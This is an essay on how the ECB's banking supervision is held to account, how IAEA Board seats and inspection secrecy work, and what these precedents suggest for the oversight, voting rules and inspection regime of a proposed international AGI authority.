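The ECB began supervising the euro area's largest banks in November 2014. It checks whether they have enough capital to absorb losses, inspects their books and can withdraw their licences. At the end of 2020 it directly supervised 115 banks with almost 82% of the area's banking assets (Adina Akbik, *Overseeing the European Central Bank in Banking Supervision*, 2022). National authorities supervise the smaller banks. A Supervisory Board of ECB representatives and national supervisors inside the ECB drafts the decisions, which take effect unless the Governing Council objects.

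### Why supervision came with stricter duties

Before 2014, banking supervision was mostly a national task. In Germany, for example, the finance ministry oversaw the banking supervisor, and the Bundestag could make the minister answer for it. Moving supervision to the ECB weakened this link. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013* (2013), which gave the ECB its new powers, therefore rests on the principle that any such transfer should come with matching transparency and accountability. It gives national parliaments a role because a decision about one bank can affect a country's public finances, as well as the bank's customers and staff.

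The treaties also leave more room for oversight of banking supervision than of monetary policy. The ECB largely chooses its own monetary policy tools, but as a supervisor it mostly applies banking laws that the European Parliament and the Council wrote. The Parliament can therefore check whether the ECB follows those laws and can help change them. Diane Fromage, in *Democratic Accountability in the Banking Union*, adds that expectations of accountability had risen since the ECB's founding, which helps explain why the chair of the Supervisory Board, unlike the ECB's president, needs the Parliament's approval.

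The Parliament also delayed its final vote until the ECB promised it better information. It had this leverage because, although it could only give an opinion on the regulation itself, a companion law on the European Banking Authority needed its consent. Agence Europe's *EP-ECB cooperation and information exchange agreement* (2013) reported that the ECB agreed that September to supply a meaningful record of its supervisory discussions. National parliaments would have similar leverage before they ratified an AGI treaty, but would lose most of it afterwards.

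The ECB's accountability for banking supervision differs most from its accountability for monetary policy in its dealings with national parliaments. It has a formal relationship with them as a supervisor, but it is not accountable to them for monetary policy. Two ECB officials, Giovannini and Jamet (2020), explain in *Matching Accountability with Independence* that this is because its monetary policy objective covers the euro area as a whole.

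### How each channel works

The regulation sets out the main channels, and the *Interinstitutional Agreement between the European Parliament and the European Central Bank* (2013) adds much of the detail.

| Channel | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report | The board's chair presents it to the Parliament in public, and national parliaments also receive it | The Parliament's response does not bind the ECB |
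| Public hearings | The chair appears before the Parliament's economic committee twice a year, and the committee can invite the chair to extra sessions | About 28 questions compete for 90 to 120 minutes |
| Written questions | Members send them through the committee's chair, and the ECB must reply within five weeks | Secrecy rules protect information about individual banks |
| Closed meetings | The committee's chair requests one in writing, with reasons, and attends with the vice-chairs | Nobody may take minutes or reveal the discussion |
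| Board records | The committee receives a record of the Supervisory Board's discussions and an annotated list of decisions | Members see a non-confidential version |
| Appointments | The Parliament approves or rejects candidates for chair and vice-chair | Only the ECB can propose them |
| Removals | National ministers can remove the chair if the ECB proposes it and the Parliament approves | The Parliament cannot start the formal process |
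| Finance ministers | The Eurogroup can question the chair and receives the annual report | The exchanges are confidential |
| National parliaments | They can send written questions and invite a board member to discuss their country's banks | The regulation does not oblige the board member to come |

The power to approve appointments looks the strongest. The ECB must give the committee a shortlist of at least two names three weeks before choosing a candidate. The full Parliament must then approve the candidate, and it can reject an unsuitable one but cannot choose a replacement. In 2023 the committee reportedly preferred Margarita Delgado of the Bank of Spain, but the ECB proposed Claudia Buch of the Bundesbank, and the Parliament approved her.

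The Parliament has little power over the chair once the chair is in office. The five-year term is not renewable, and the only grounds for removal are serious misconduct and no longer meeting the conditions for the job. If the Parliament says those grounds exist, the ECB must respond within four weeks, but it can refuse to propose a removal. The vice-chair, who also sits on the ECB's Executive Board, is even harder to remove because they must first be compulsorily retired from that board. The Parliament does not control the supervisors' funding either, since banks pay for supervision through annual fees.

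Fromage objects to the Eurogroup's role, which has weaker transparency rules than the Council. Its finance ministers have expert staff and may well ask better questions than members of the European Parliament. But because they meet in private, voters cannot tell whether their minister is pressing the ECB to be stricter or asking it to be lenient with a bank at home.

### What members asked and what the ECB answered

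Akbik, a political scientist who earlier published as Maricut-Akbik, studied 283 letters and 13 public hearings from October 2013 to April 2018. She split them into 706 single-topic questions and classified each by what the member of parliament wanted and how the ECB replied.

Of the 706 questions, 111 asked for the ECB's opinion on matters such as draft laws. Akbik does not count these as oversight, because they do not concern the bank's past conduct. Half of the remaining 595 asked for information, and 36% asked the ECB to justify something it had done. Only 73, about 10% of all 706, demanded a change in a decision or in the bank's conduct, and ten asked for sanctions against somebody.

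The ECB gave an explicit answer to 335 of those 595 questions, or 56%. Akbik reports 47% because she divides by all 706 questions. An explicit answer could be a refusal to change anything. Across all 706, the ECB said 95 times that the matter was outside its powers, and 49 times it was evasive or ran out of time.

The ECB refused outright to answer on secrecy grounds only 24 times, but this number understates the problem. In later years the chair often described what the ECB would do with any bank in a similar position, which Akbik counts as a form of justification. This was more helpful than silence, but members still could not find out whether the ECB had missed the warning signs at a particular bank.

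Some of the 95 replies that cited the limits of the ECB's powers were fair, since other bodies handle money laundering and consumer protection, but others are harder to judge. Nuno Melo, a Portuguese member, sent 12 letters about the failure of Banif, a small bank that Portugal's central bank supervised. The ECB had limited Banif's access to central bank money before it failed, yet the Supervisory Board's chair, Danièle Nouy, repeatedly referred him to the Portuguese authorities. Bovens describes this as the problem of many hands, in which it is hard to hold any one body responsible because several were involved.

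The ECB once revised draft guidance after members of the European Parliament objected to it. The draft, published in 2017, covered how much money banks should set aside for new loans that borrowers stopped repaying. The Parliament's lawyers examined it, and members from several parties argued that it exceeded the ECB's powers by creating new obligations for banks. They also objected that it would take effect within three months. The Parliament's president wrote to the ECB, and members raised the subject repeatedly at a hearing that November. The ECB then reworded a passage that seemed to make banks prove that they had set aside enough, and postponed the start from January to April 2018.

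When members accused the ECB of favouring Deutsche Bank in a 2016 stress test, they relied heavily on a Financial Times article. They seldom had such good material. The test simulated how banks would cope with a severe recession, and the ECB had counted Deutsche Bank's sale of a stake in a Chinese bank before the sale was complete. The ECB answered nine letters in almost identical words, saying that completion was a formality and that no other bank had formally requested the same treatment. Many members were unconvinced but could not check the other banks' files.

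Whether members could tell a good decision from a bad one is a better test of oversight than how often the ECB changed course, and on individual banks they mostly could not. The ECB changed course only once in more than four years, but this does not prove that oversight failed. The regulation forbids the ECB to take instructions, and a supervisor that gave way whenever a politician complained about a local bank would be a bad one.

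Fromage also found that members of the European Parliament asked fewer written questions over time, falling from about forty a year in 2017 and 2018 to only a dozen in 2021. She suggests that they lost interest because there had been no new banking crisis and one of the most active questioners had left. National parliaments made very little use of their rights, and most of their questions came from the Bundestag. The regulation remains in force in 2026, and Buch, whose term began in January 2024, answers to the same committee.

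### Explaining the process or defending the decision

Dawson, Bobić and Maricut-Akbik (2019) argue in *Reconciling Independence and Accountability at the European Central Bank* that an institution can answer many questions and still not be very accountable. They distinguish procedural accountability, in which an institution explains how it reached a decision, from substantive accountability, in which it defends the decision itself, changes bad policies and makes amends for errors of judgement. They think the ECB mostly offers the procedural kind.

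One of their examples is a 2015 public consultation on harmonising national exemptions from EU banking rules. Some respondents asked whether such detailed harmonisation was necessary or proportionate. The ECB replied mainly that its mandate allowed it, which did not answer their question.

In June 2017, the ECB declared Banco Popular and two Italian banks failing or likely to fail. Members sent 13 letters about the three banks that spring and summer, and the ECB at first declined to discuss the banks individually. In August it published its assessments with the confidential parts removed. Over the following year, members did not mention the three banks in letters or at hearings with the chair.

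Dawson and colleagues conclude that publishing information achieves little if nobody uses it to challenge a decision. They are right about the Parliament, though shareholders and journalists may have found the documents more useful. Timing probably mattered too, because by August the decisions were two months old and hard to undo.

These critics set a demanding standard. The ECB would no longer be independent if the Parliament could make it reverse any decision the Parliament thought mistaken. The critics accept this trade-off, and their main complaint is that the ECB denies it by calling independence and accountability two sides of the same coin. A reasonable compromise would be to require the ECB to defend the substance of its decisions but leave it free to keep them.

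### What outsiders learned about Monte dei Paschi

Most questions in Akbik's study were about particular banks, and Monte dei Paschi di Siena was among the banks that drew the most attention. In July 2016 the Italian bank came last among the 51 banks in the EU's stress test. That December it failed to raise €5 billion from private investors. A few days later it announced that the ECB now put its capital shortfall at €8.8 billion.

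Even Italy's finance minister, Pier Carlo Padoan, complained that the ECB had not properly explained the new figure. The Bank of Italy published an outline of the calculation that week. In 2017 the Italian state put about €5.4 billion into Monte dei Paschi with the European Commission's approval. EU law allowed this kind of rescue only for a solvent bank, and the ECB judged that Monte dei Paschi was solvent.

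Outsiders could therefore see the stress test result, the size of the shortfall and the cost to taxpayers, but not what the ECB's inspectors had found in the loan book, what the ECB had told the bank's managers in earlier years, or its full reasons for considering the bank solvent. Nouy said in 2016 that the ECB could not comment on its dealings with individual banks. Braun treats the rescue as a case of politicians letting the ECB be drawn into highly political decisions, but outsiders could not judge how well it had made those decisions without seeing the file.

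The agreement with the Parliament provides for the release of non-confidential information after a bank is wound up. Monte dei Paschi survived, so this rule did not apply. As a result, the taxpayers who paid for its rescue had a weaker claim to an explanation than the creditors of a bank that closed. Maricut-Akbik, in *Can the European Parliament make the European Central Bank accountable?*, suggests allowing disclosure after a bank fails or after enough time has passed. A time limit on secrecy would also cover rescued banks. Secrecy prevents bank runs and encourages banks to be frank with their supervisor. The risk of a run fades within a few years, but banks might be less frank if they knew their files would eventually become public. Ten years would probably be long enough to protect most of that frankness, and would open the 2016 file on Monte dei Paschi about now.

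Monte dei Paschi needed the ECB's permission for its 2025 takeover of Mediobanca, a Milan investment bank. The public learned in June of that year, from Monte dei Paschi itself, that the ECB had given permission.

### The auditors' fight for documents

Auditors can inspect files that a parliament cannot discuss in public. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's finances, may examine the "operational efficiency" of the ECB's management, and the regulation extends this power to banking supervision. The Court and the ECB disagreed about which documents such an audit required.

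The auditors' first report on the new system, in 2016, was incomplete. Public Finance Focus' *Auditors claim ECB held back information for review of banking oversight* quotes Neven Mates, who led the audit, as saying that the ECB withheld many documents the auditors thought necessary. The ECB said the documents were not needed. It therefore helped decide what its own auditors needed to see. The auditors still found that the ECB relied too heavily on national authorities.

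In January 2019 the auditors took the dispute to the EU's lawmakers. In their appeal, *European Central Bank must allow full scrutiny of banking supervision*, they warned that they could not do their job properly without better access. They cited three times the ECB had denied them crucial documents, and asked for the rules to be changed if necessary (Bloomberg News, *EU Auditors Up Ante in Fight With ECB Over Document Access*, 2019). Their president, Klaus-Heiner Lehne, stressed that they did not want to audit monetary policy.

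The ECB and the European Court of Auditors reached an understanding in August 2019, nearly five years after supervision began. The ECB promised the auditors all the documents they needed, with sensitive information about individual banks available in a controlled environment (ECB, 2019). In 2023 the auditors published an audit of how the ECB dealt with risky lending. They found that the ECB had increased its efforts but had not raised capital requirements enough for the banks with the most serious problems. Members of the Parliament would have been very unlikely to reach that finding through their letters to the ECB.

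By Bovens's definition of accountability, these channels work well for questioning but unevenly for information, since members of parliament learn much about general policy but little about particular banks. The auditors provide some of the missing information, but they can only recommend changes. The channels are weakest at imposing consequences, although the Parliament can reject a candidate for chair and, together with the Council, rewrite the banking laws. It has even less power over monetary policy.

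### Who would question an AGI authority

An AGI authority could copy most of these channels, but there is no world parliament to use them. None of the three main designs includes a substitute with real powers, since even Christoph's citizens' forum could only give advice.

National parliaments are the simplest substitute. The treaty could oblige the authority to answer written questions from any member's parliament within five weeks and to publish the replies. If the authority refused to let a Brazilian university train a model, a committee of Brazil's Congress could ask why, and every other parliament could read the answer. The duty would have to be firmer than the ECB's, because the regulation says that the ECB "shall" reply to the European Parliament, but its preamble says only that the bank "may" reply to national ones.

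The European record suggests that most national parliaments would rarely use this right. Small ones would lack the technical staff, and the head of the authority could not travel to a hundred capitals. Neighbouring countries could share hearings and experts. But a national committee would still have power over the authority only through its own government, which might be too weak to influence it or might have agreed to the decision in private.

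A joint assembly of members of national parliaments could have the power to sanction an international authority without worldwide elections. The European Coal and Steel Community had such an assembly from the start. Its 78 members came from the six national parliaments, and a two-thirds vote could force the High Authority, the Community's executive, to resign. The assembly later became the European Parliament, which held its first direct elections in 1979.

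A joint assembly needs members who are free to oppose their governments. The treaty could require each delegation to include opposition parties, as the rules of the Council of Europe's assembly do. Forethought's nine founding countries could easily meet this condition, but China could not because its legislature has no organised opposition. If the US and China had equal delegations, Chinese members would probably vote as their government wished while American members divided along party lines. For the US–China coalition, questions from national committees and an independent audit would be safer than a joint assembly with the power to dismiss the coalition's officials.

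Where an assembly is workable, it should approve the authority's head and be able to dismiss that person by a two-thirds vote, without needing a proposal from the authority. The assembly should not be able to overturn individual decisions, such as an order to halt a training run, because its members would come under heavy pressure to protect companies at home. It would also need its own lawyers and engineers. The European Parliament changed the ECB's position with a legal opinion but achieved much less with a newspaper article. The treaty should give auditors access to the authority's files from the first day, so that they do not spend years negotiating for it.

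Some of an AGI authority's evidence would have to stay secret, so a small group of members with security clearance would have to examine it on behalf of the rest. Under the ECB's agreement, those who attend the formal closed meetings sign a promise not to reveal the discussion. By late 2018 the Parliament had never used these meetings, according to an ECB official whom Akbik cites, though members questioned the chair more sharply in informal private sessions before the public hearings. A member who learned in a closed meeting that the AGI authority had ignored a serious danger would need a lawful way to act on it. The treaty could let the cleared members refer the matter to the auditors or the tribunal by majority vote, and tell the full assembly about the referral without revealing the evidence.

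## Unequal voice in the IAEA Board and the nuclear order

Without an assembly of parliamentarians, most people would have a voice in an AGI authority only through their own government, and at the IAEA some governments have far more say than others. The United States has sat on the agency's 35-member Board of Governors every year since 1957. Kazakhstan, which mines more uranium than any other country, could not stand for election to the Board until late 2025.

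A seat matters because the Board makes the agency's most serious decisions, including whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement. When the Board found Iran in breach in June 2025, 19 governments, roughly a tenth of the agency's members, voted in favour.

### Who gets the 35 seats

Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 members of the next one. Ten are the states most advanced in nuclear technology, including uranium production. The other three are each the most advanced state in a region that has none of those ten.

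The General Conference elects the remaining 22 members for two-year terms, eleven each year. Latin America has five of these seats, Africa and Western Europe have four each, Eastern Europe has three, and the Middle East and South Asia share two. The Far East has one, South East Asia and the Pacific share one, and the other two move between regions. In practice, each regional group usually decides whose turn it is.

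About 180 states belong to the IAEA. Of these, 13 are designated Board members and 12 belong to no regional group. The remaining 155 or so share the 11 seats that open each year, so on average each could expect to serve two years in every 14.

Designated members seldom have to wait for a seat, because the same states tend to be designated again. They vote on the next year's list and may serve again immediately, whereas elected members must step down after their term. There is also no agreed measure of which states are "most advanced", so it is easiest to name the same ones again. All ten countries that held seats for their technology in 1957 held them again in 1973, according to the lists in Mayhew's archival study. In 1969 the US itself spoke of "11 de facto permanent members".

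The Board has occasionally broken the habit, as in 1977, when it gave South Africa's place to Egypt because of apartheid. But it has kept Russia throughout the war in Ukraine. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) called Russia's conduct as a designated member unacceptable, but acknowledged that the decision to designate the most advanced countries followed the Statute. Because the test for designation is technical skill, it gives objectors no grounds for removing a state over its conduct.

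### Kazakhstan's three decades outside a group

A state can stand for election to the Board only if it belongs to a regional group. The agency's staff don't assign states to groups, and no group has to admit an applicant or even reply. Some exclusions are openly political, such as the Arab governments' refusal to share a group with Israel. Others probably have more to do with the wait for a seat, which grows with each new member.

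Kazakhstan told the General Conference in 2021 that it had been trying to join a regional group for 30 years. In 2023 it circulated a list of 17 states in the same position, and the Conference voted 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions, to encourage the groups to show "appropriate flexibility". A support group for these states later suggested that any regional group that had left an application unanswered should give one nomination to an excluded state, one time only, but the suggestion had no result.

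Just before the 2025 General Conference, Kazakhstan nominated itself for a Far East seat that was due to go to the Philippines. Some governments feared that the contest would disrupt the whole meeting. After hard bargaining, much of it on the conference floor, the Far East group agreed to admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless somebody objected before the Board met in November. Mayhew reports that Kazakhstan apparently asked for a ballot separate from Kyrgyzstan's, possibly so that opponents would have to reject it by name. The Philippines was among the eleven countries the Conference elected to the Board (IAEA 2025), and Kazakhstan later joined the Far East group.

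Twelve states were still outside the IAEA's regional groups in September 2026. After decades of requests and a lopsided vote had failed to get Kazakhstan into a group, it got in by threatening to embarrass its neighbours. A small island state could not count on that tactic working.

An AGI treaty with regional seats could assign every country to a group when it joins, but the dispute over Israel would probably resurface during the negotiations. It would be simpler to let any country without a group stand for election on its own.

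### Seventy years without a seat formula

Developing countries objected to the Board before it existed. During the 1956 negotiations, India warned that domination by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. The next year India received a designated seat as the most advanced country in South Asia. By 1969 its delegate was welcoming the view that the agency needed the most advanced states to take part continuously.

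Other governments were just as likely to favour formulas that suited them. Belgium, then a major uranium producer, thought producers should have seats by right. In 1977 African and Asian states pointed out that Africa had 23% of the members (25 of 109) but only 15% of the seats. The US replied that technical advancement and financial contributions should count as well as geography, and Bangladesh accused it of inventing a new definition of equitable distribution.

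In 1988 a working group tested six ways of dividing the seats: by number of states, population, nuclear power, research capacity, uranium production and financial contributions. It concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. Experts tried again in the 1990s and largely agreed on which criteria should count in choosing designated members. They did not agree on how much weight to give each one, and the weights would have decided who got the seats.

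The Board grew during these disputes, from 23 seats in 1957 to 25 in 1963, 34 in 1973 and 35 in 1984. The 35th seat was for China, and the Board recommended it without discussion, although African and Asian requests for more seats had been unresolved for seven years. But the agency's membership grew much faster than the Board, so the share of members with a seat fell from 38% in 1957 to 33% in 1973 and about 19% today.

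Since 2015 Iran has complained at the General Conference about the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technologically advanced states. Britain answered that the Board was the agency's highest policy-making body, which does not explain why the same states should stay on it. The US answered that the 1999 amendment was the proper way to change the membership, but its reply was weakened by the fact that it had not accepted the amendment itself. The Board had spent years pressing Iran about its nuclear programme, which gave Iran a reason to want a weaker Board, but Iran's description of the membership was largely accurate.

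Elections would not automatically have been fairer, because small or unpopular regions need reserved seats even when every state has an equal vote. In 1961 the General Conference voted to add seats for Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, but at the same session it passed over an African candidate for an existing seat. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which some members called second-class membership.

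### Five states with different obligations

The Non-Proliferation Treaty creates a deeper inequality than the Board does. It recognises only the US, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, because only they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other parties must place all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, whereas the five accept inspections voluntarily. Each of the five offers a list of civilian sites and can remove sites from it, and the agency chooses a few of those listed to inspect.

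In return for giving up nuclear weapons, the other countries received a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. *A Broken Bargain?* (2026), from the British nuclear policy think tank BASIC, says the treaty also rests on collective security among the countries without nuclear weapons. For example, Brazil is safer if Argentina has no bomb, whether or not the US disarms.

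Many of these countries complain that disarmament has not followed. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mainly through American and Russian cuts around the end of the Cold War. But none of the five has agreed to a date for giving up its last weapon. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years* notes that, for the first time since 1972, no agreement limits the American and Russian arsenals. China's arsenal is growing rapidly.

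The treaty's 191 parties review it every five years, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the deadlock largely to one paragraph saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the association that the US insisted on keeping this language. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA safeguards. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the draft forward.

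A single regional issue caused the deadlock, as in 2015 and 2022 (Goodman, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, 2026), so the broken promise of disarmament does not fully explain this failure. Yet the draft had already become weaker on the nuclear states' obligations, according to IPS News (2026), so even a successful conference would have given the other countries little. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear states not to assume that others would keep their obligations if the nuclear states did not keep their own (Global Issues, *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus*, 2026).

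The review conferences also show a drawback of giving states an equal voice. They work by consensus, so Iran and the US could each block an agreement, and none was reached. The IAEA's Board, which has unequal seats and decides by majority vote, had been able to reach a finding on Iran the year before.

### The case for giving the powerful more

Defenders of the NPT argue that it did not create the inequality. The five nuclear-weapon states already had their weapons and would not have joined a treaty that required them to disarm first. Belgium made a similar point about the IAEA in 1956, saying that without the uranium producers "there would be no Agency". In the 1980s, Belgium also thought no reform of the Board could pass unless it preserved the "blocking third", the share of seats that lets a group of states stop major decisions.

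The results give this argument some support. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. American security guarantees probably kept some countries from building a bomb, so the treaty is not the only reason the number stayed low. Still, an unequal treaty that almost every country joined has very likely done more good than an equal one would have if the US and the Soviet Union had ignored it.

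But even if the nuclear powers would not have signed in 1968 without their privileges, it does not follow that they should keep them indefinitely. The argument also conflates a guaranteed seat with exemption from inspection. A powerful state may need a guaranteed seat before it will join, but that does not mean its facilities should be exempt from inspection.

### An AI version of the nuclear order

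If an AGI authority designated board members for their technical lead, the US and China would in effect have permanent seats. This might be unavoidable, since neither would be likely to join a body it could not influence. Other countries would dispute the remaining seats. The Netherlands would want chip-making machines to count, India would point to its engineers and many users, and Brazil might ask for a regional seat. The IAEA's members could not settle such an argument in decades, so the founders should write a formula into the treaty while they still need each other's signatures. An outside body could then recalculate the ranking each year, so that sitting members would not vote on their own places.

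Exempting the leading countries from inspection would do more harm in AI than it has in nuclear safeguards, whose main purpose is to stop new countries from getting nuclear weapons. The most dangerous AI systems would probably appear first in the countries that were already ahead, so an authority that inspected Brazil thoroughly and the US only by invitation could miss them.

The NPT's cut-off date would also be a bad precedent. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and was recognised as a nuclear-weapon state. India first tested in 1974, so it could have joined only as a state without nuclear weapons, and it never did. If governments expected an AGI treaty to recognise whoever had built AGI by the day of signature, they would have a strong reason to rush to build it before then, and those that were behind would also have a strong reason to delay the talks. A treaty could reduce these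 incentives by applying the same limits and inspections to every AGI project, whenever it began.

### Counting states, people or computers

Kauffmann (2025), in *Reforming multilateral institutions towards more justice in voice and representation*, contrasts international bodies that set rules with financial institutions. The rule-setting bodies mostly give each member one vote and act by consensus, while in financial institutions the contributors make the decisions. Forethought's plan to tie votes to equity follows the financial model. An authority could also weight votes by population, or use a double majority, which requires a proposal to pass two tests. Euro governments use a double majority to choose the ECB's leaders, with one test counting countries and the other counting people.

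A hypothetical authority with five members shows how much the choice matters. In round numbers, the US has 340 million people, China 1,410 million, India 1,460 million, Nigeria 230 million and Brazil 210 million. Suppose the US owns 60% of their combined AI computing power, China 30%, India 5%, Brazil 4% and Nigeria 1%. A proposal passes a test if its supporters have more than half of whatever the test counts.

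| Countries in favour | States | Population | Computing | States and population | States and computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, China | 2 of 5 | 48% | 90% | Fails | Fails |
| China, India | 2 of 5 | 79% | 35% | Fails | Fails |
| US, Brazil, Nigeria | 3 of 5 | 21% | 65% | Fails | Passes |
| India, Brazil, Nigeria | 3 of 5 | 52% | 10% | Passes | Fails |

Each test has an obvious flaw when used alone. Weighting votes by computing power lets the US decide everything by itself. Weighting them by population lets China and India outvote the other three, and it gives the extra votes to governments, including China's, which its citizens cannot vote out. One vote per state lets the US, Brazil and Nigeria win with a fifth of the five countries' combined population.

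A double majority of states and population prevents the last two problems, but India, Brazil and Nigeria could then order a halt to training although they own only a tenth of the computing power. The US and China would probably ignore the order or leave. Adding computing power as a third test would prevent such an order, but it would give the US a veto, because the other four members have 91% of the people but only 40% of the computing power. China would have no veto, because the US could pass all three tests with India and Brazil, so China would have a good reason to refuse the whole arrangement.

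No formula removes this conflict, but the founders could use different rules for different decisions. Raising a training limit exposes everyone to more danger, so it should require majorities of both states and population. In the example, the US and China could not raise it by themselves. Lowering the limit depends on chip owners' cooperation, so the voting rule for that decision may have to take computing power into account.

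A country with a veto over lowering the limit could, however, relax the rules by blocking every change, because a fixed limit allows more danger as algorithms improve. The veto should therefore cover only decisions to accept less danger than before, not technical updates that keep the danger at the agreed level.

A vote also helps a government less if it cannot judge what it is voting on. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an opinion piece by a former IAEA insider, describes senior officials at the agency who came from countries with few nuclear experts of their own. The essay argues that the UN's scientific panel on AI has the same problem, since more than two-thirds of its 40 members come from the Global North or hold a second nationality there. A careful voting formula would do little for Nigeria if its officials had to rely on American engineers to explain what a training limit meant.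 The authority could set aside part of its budget for a technical office that worked only for members without large AI companies, and give that office the same access to inspection data as the American and Chinese delegations.

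## Secrecy of nuclear inspection findings and what the public may know

Every IAEA member government can read at least some of the agency's inspection reports. The public officially sees very little of them and often learns about the most important findings from leaks.

### How a finding at Fordow became public

In January 2023, IAEA inspectors visited Fordow, an underground Iranian plant that enriches uranium, which means raising its share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Iran had told the agency that it was enriching uranium to 60% there, while nuclear weapons typically use about 90%. The inspectors noticed that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling the agency, and they took samples from the equipment. Laboratory tests found particles enriched to 83.7%.

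Inspectors usually compare the operator's books with what they count and weigh, collect footage from the agency's cameras, check its seals and take samples. The samples go to laboratories under code numbers, so the analysts don't know which country they came from. Specialists at headquarters then combine the results with the country's own declarations and satellite images.

The Director General decides how much of this to report to the Board. The quarterly report on Iran of 28 February included the Fordow result and Iran's explanation that the enrichment level had fluctuated by accident. By then the public had known about the particles for nine days, because diplomats had told Bloomberg. In May the agency reported that it had no further questions about the particles. The leak had revealed a serious finding before the agency had worked out what it meant.

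### Who may see what

Article VII.F of the IAEA Statute forbids the Director General and the staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn through their work. More detailed rules are in the safeguards agreement that each country signs, which usually follows a model called INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 5 of the IAEA model bars the agency from passing on what it learns to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions:

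- Specific information may go to the Board, and to staff who need it for safeguards work, but only as far as the agency's duties require.
- The Board may publish summarised information on nuclear material if the countries directly concerned agree.

On paper, the inspected country therefore has a veto over publication.

The agency also gives the Board an annual Safeguards Implementation Report, which contains the agency's conclusions and the problems its inspectors met. The report is restricted, but the public gets a short Safeguards Statement drawn from it. The statement for 2024 covered 190 states and more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International. These figures measure how much work the inspectors did but not how well it went.

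Even the short statement can be published only with the Board's permission. In June 2026 Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna asked the Board to make the statement for 2025 public. Governments sometimes reveal more in their speeches. The EU, for example, regretted that the agency had again been unable to draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in Ukraine remained in peaceful use. It said conditions outside Ukraine's control had kept inspectors from checking some of the material.

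The Board can also release its own documents. In 1996 it decided to release most of them after two years, but it never published that decision. McIntosh and Burr report in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* that they obtained the proposal behind the decision, which exempted the Safeguards Implementation Report, papers from closed sessions and anything else the Board chose. They found in 2015 that the Board had released very few documents. Historians could read the record of a 1969 Board meeting at the US National Archives but not at the agency's own archive in Vienna.

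### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Governments have three good reasons to want secrecy. Inspectors see industrial processes that competitors would like to copy. Under the rules of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, officials weigh a company's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate before they send the company's sensitive information to the IAEA. Details of how a centrifuge works could also help another country build a bomb. And a precise description of a nuclear site could help someone attack it. Iran raised this danger with the IAEA in 2005, twenty years before Israel and the United States bombed its sites.

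These reasons do not justify all of the secrecy. Henry Sokolski, who runs a non-proliferation research centre in Washington, told McIntosh and Burr that he had once seen a non-public report on how often the agency's cameras in one country were not working. Publishing such a figure each year would help a thief or a bomber very little, but it would let outsiders judge how closely the agency was watching. Without such figures, they have to take the agency's conclusions on trust, because no independent scientist can repeat its accounting for a country's uranium.

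Secrecy may also harm the agency. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, thought that a perceived lack of transparency had contributed to distrust of the agency's staff. She wanted the Board to publish the Safeguards Implementation Report, as the staff had proposed several times.

### Iran's complaints and the loss of access

In a letter reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), Iran's ambassador to the agency, Kazem Gharib Abadi, complained that reports on Iran were posted on a website with more than 1,000 users from all the member states, and that the media regularly had them before the official release. He also thought the reports contained too much detail, such as quantities of nuclear material in grams, and wanted the Board to publish them only with Iran's consent.

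The wording of paragraph 5 gives him a reasonable case, since the Board has often released detailed reports on Iran without Iran's consent. The best reply is that the Statute requires the Board to report a breach to all members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, which it could hardly do while withholding the evidence. Still, a country that reads its agreement literally will see each release as a violation of it.

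The dispute became much more serious in June 2025. The US, Britain, France and Germany asked the Board to find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, citing questions about nuclear material at undeclared sites that had been unresolved for more than six years (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2025). Journalists had obtained Grossi's confidential assessment of these questions on 31 May. The Board adopted the resolution on 12 June, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iranian officials accused Grossi of giving Israel a pretext and the agency of passing it information. Grossi rejected this and pointed out that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

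The timing is weak evidence that the agency was serving Israel, because the unanswered questions were years old and Israel had extensive intelligence of its own. But outsiders can't rule it out by checking who received what, because the agency keeps those records secret too.

Inspectors then lost most of their access. The Iranian law that suspended cooperation also put conditions on their return. By November 2025, they had visited many of the facilities the attacks had missed (IAEA 2025). A new war that began on 28 February 2026 also hit nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Iran cited its security and an American reward offer for nuclear information (EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press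 Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026)).

The agency was most worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on the day of the Board's 2025 vote and which no inspector has ever entered. The public knows of this concern because a Reuters reporter saw another confidential report (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). At the Board, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

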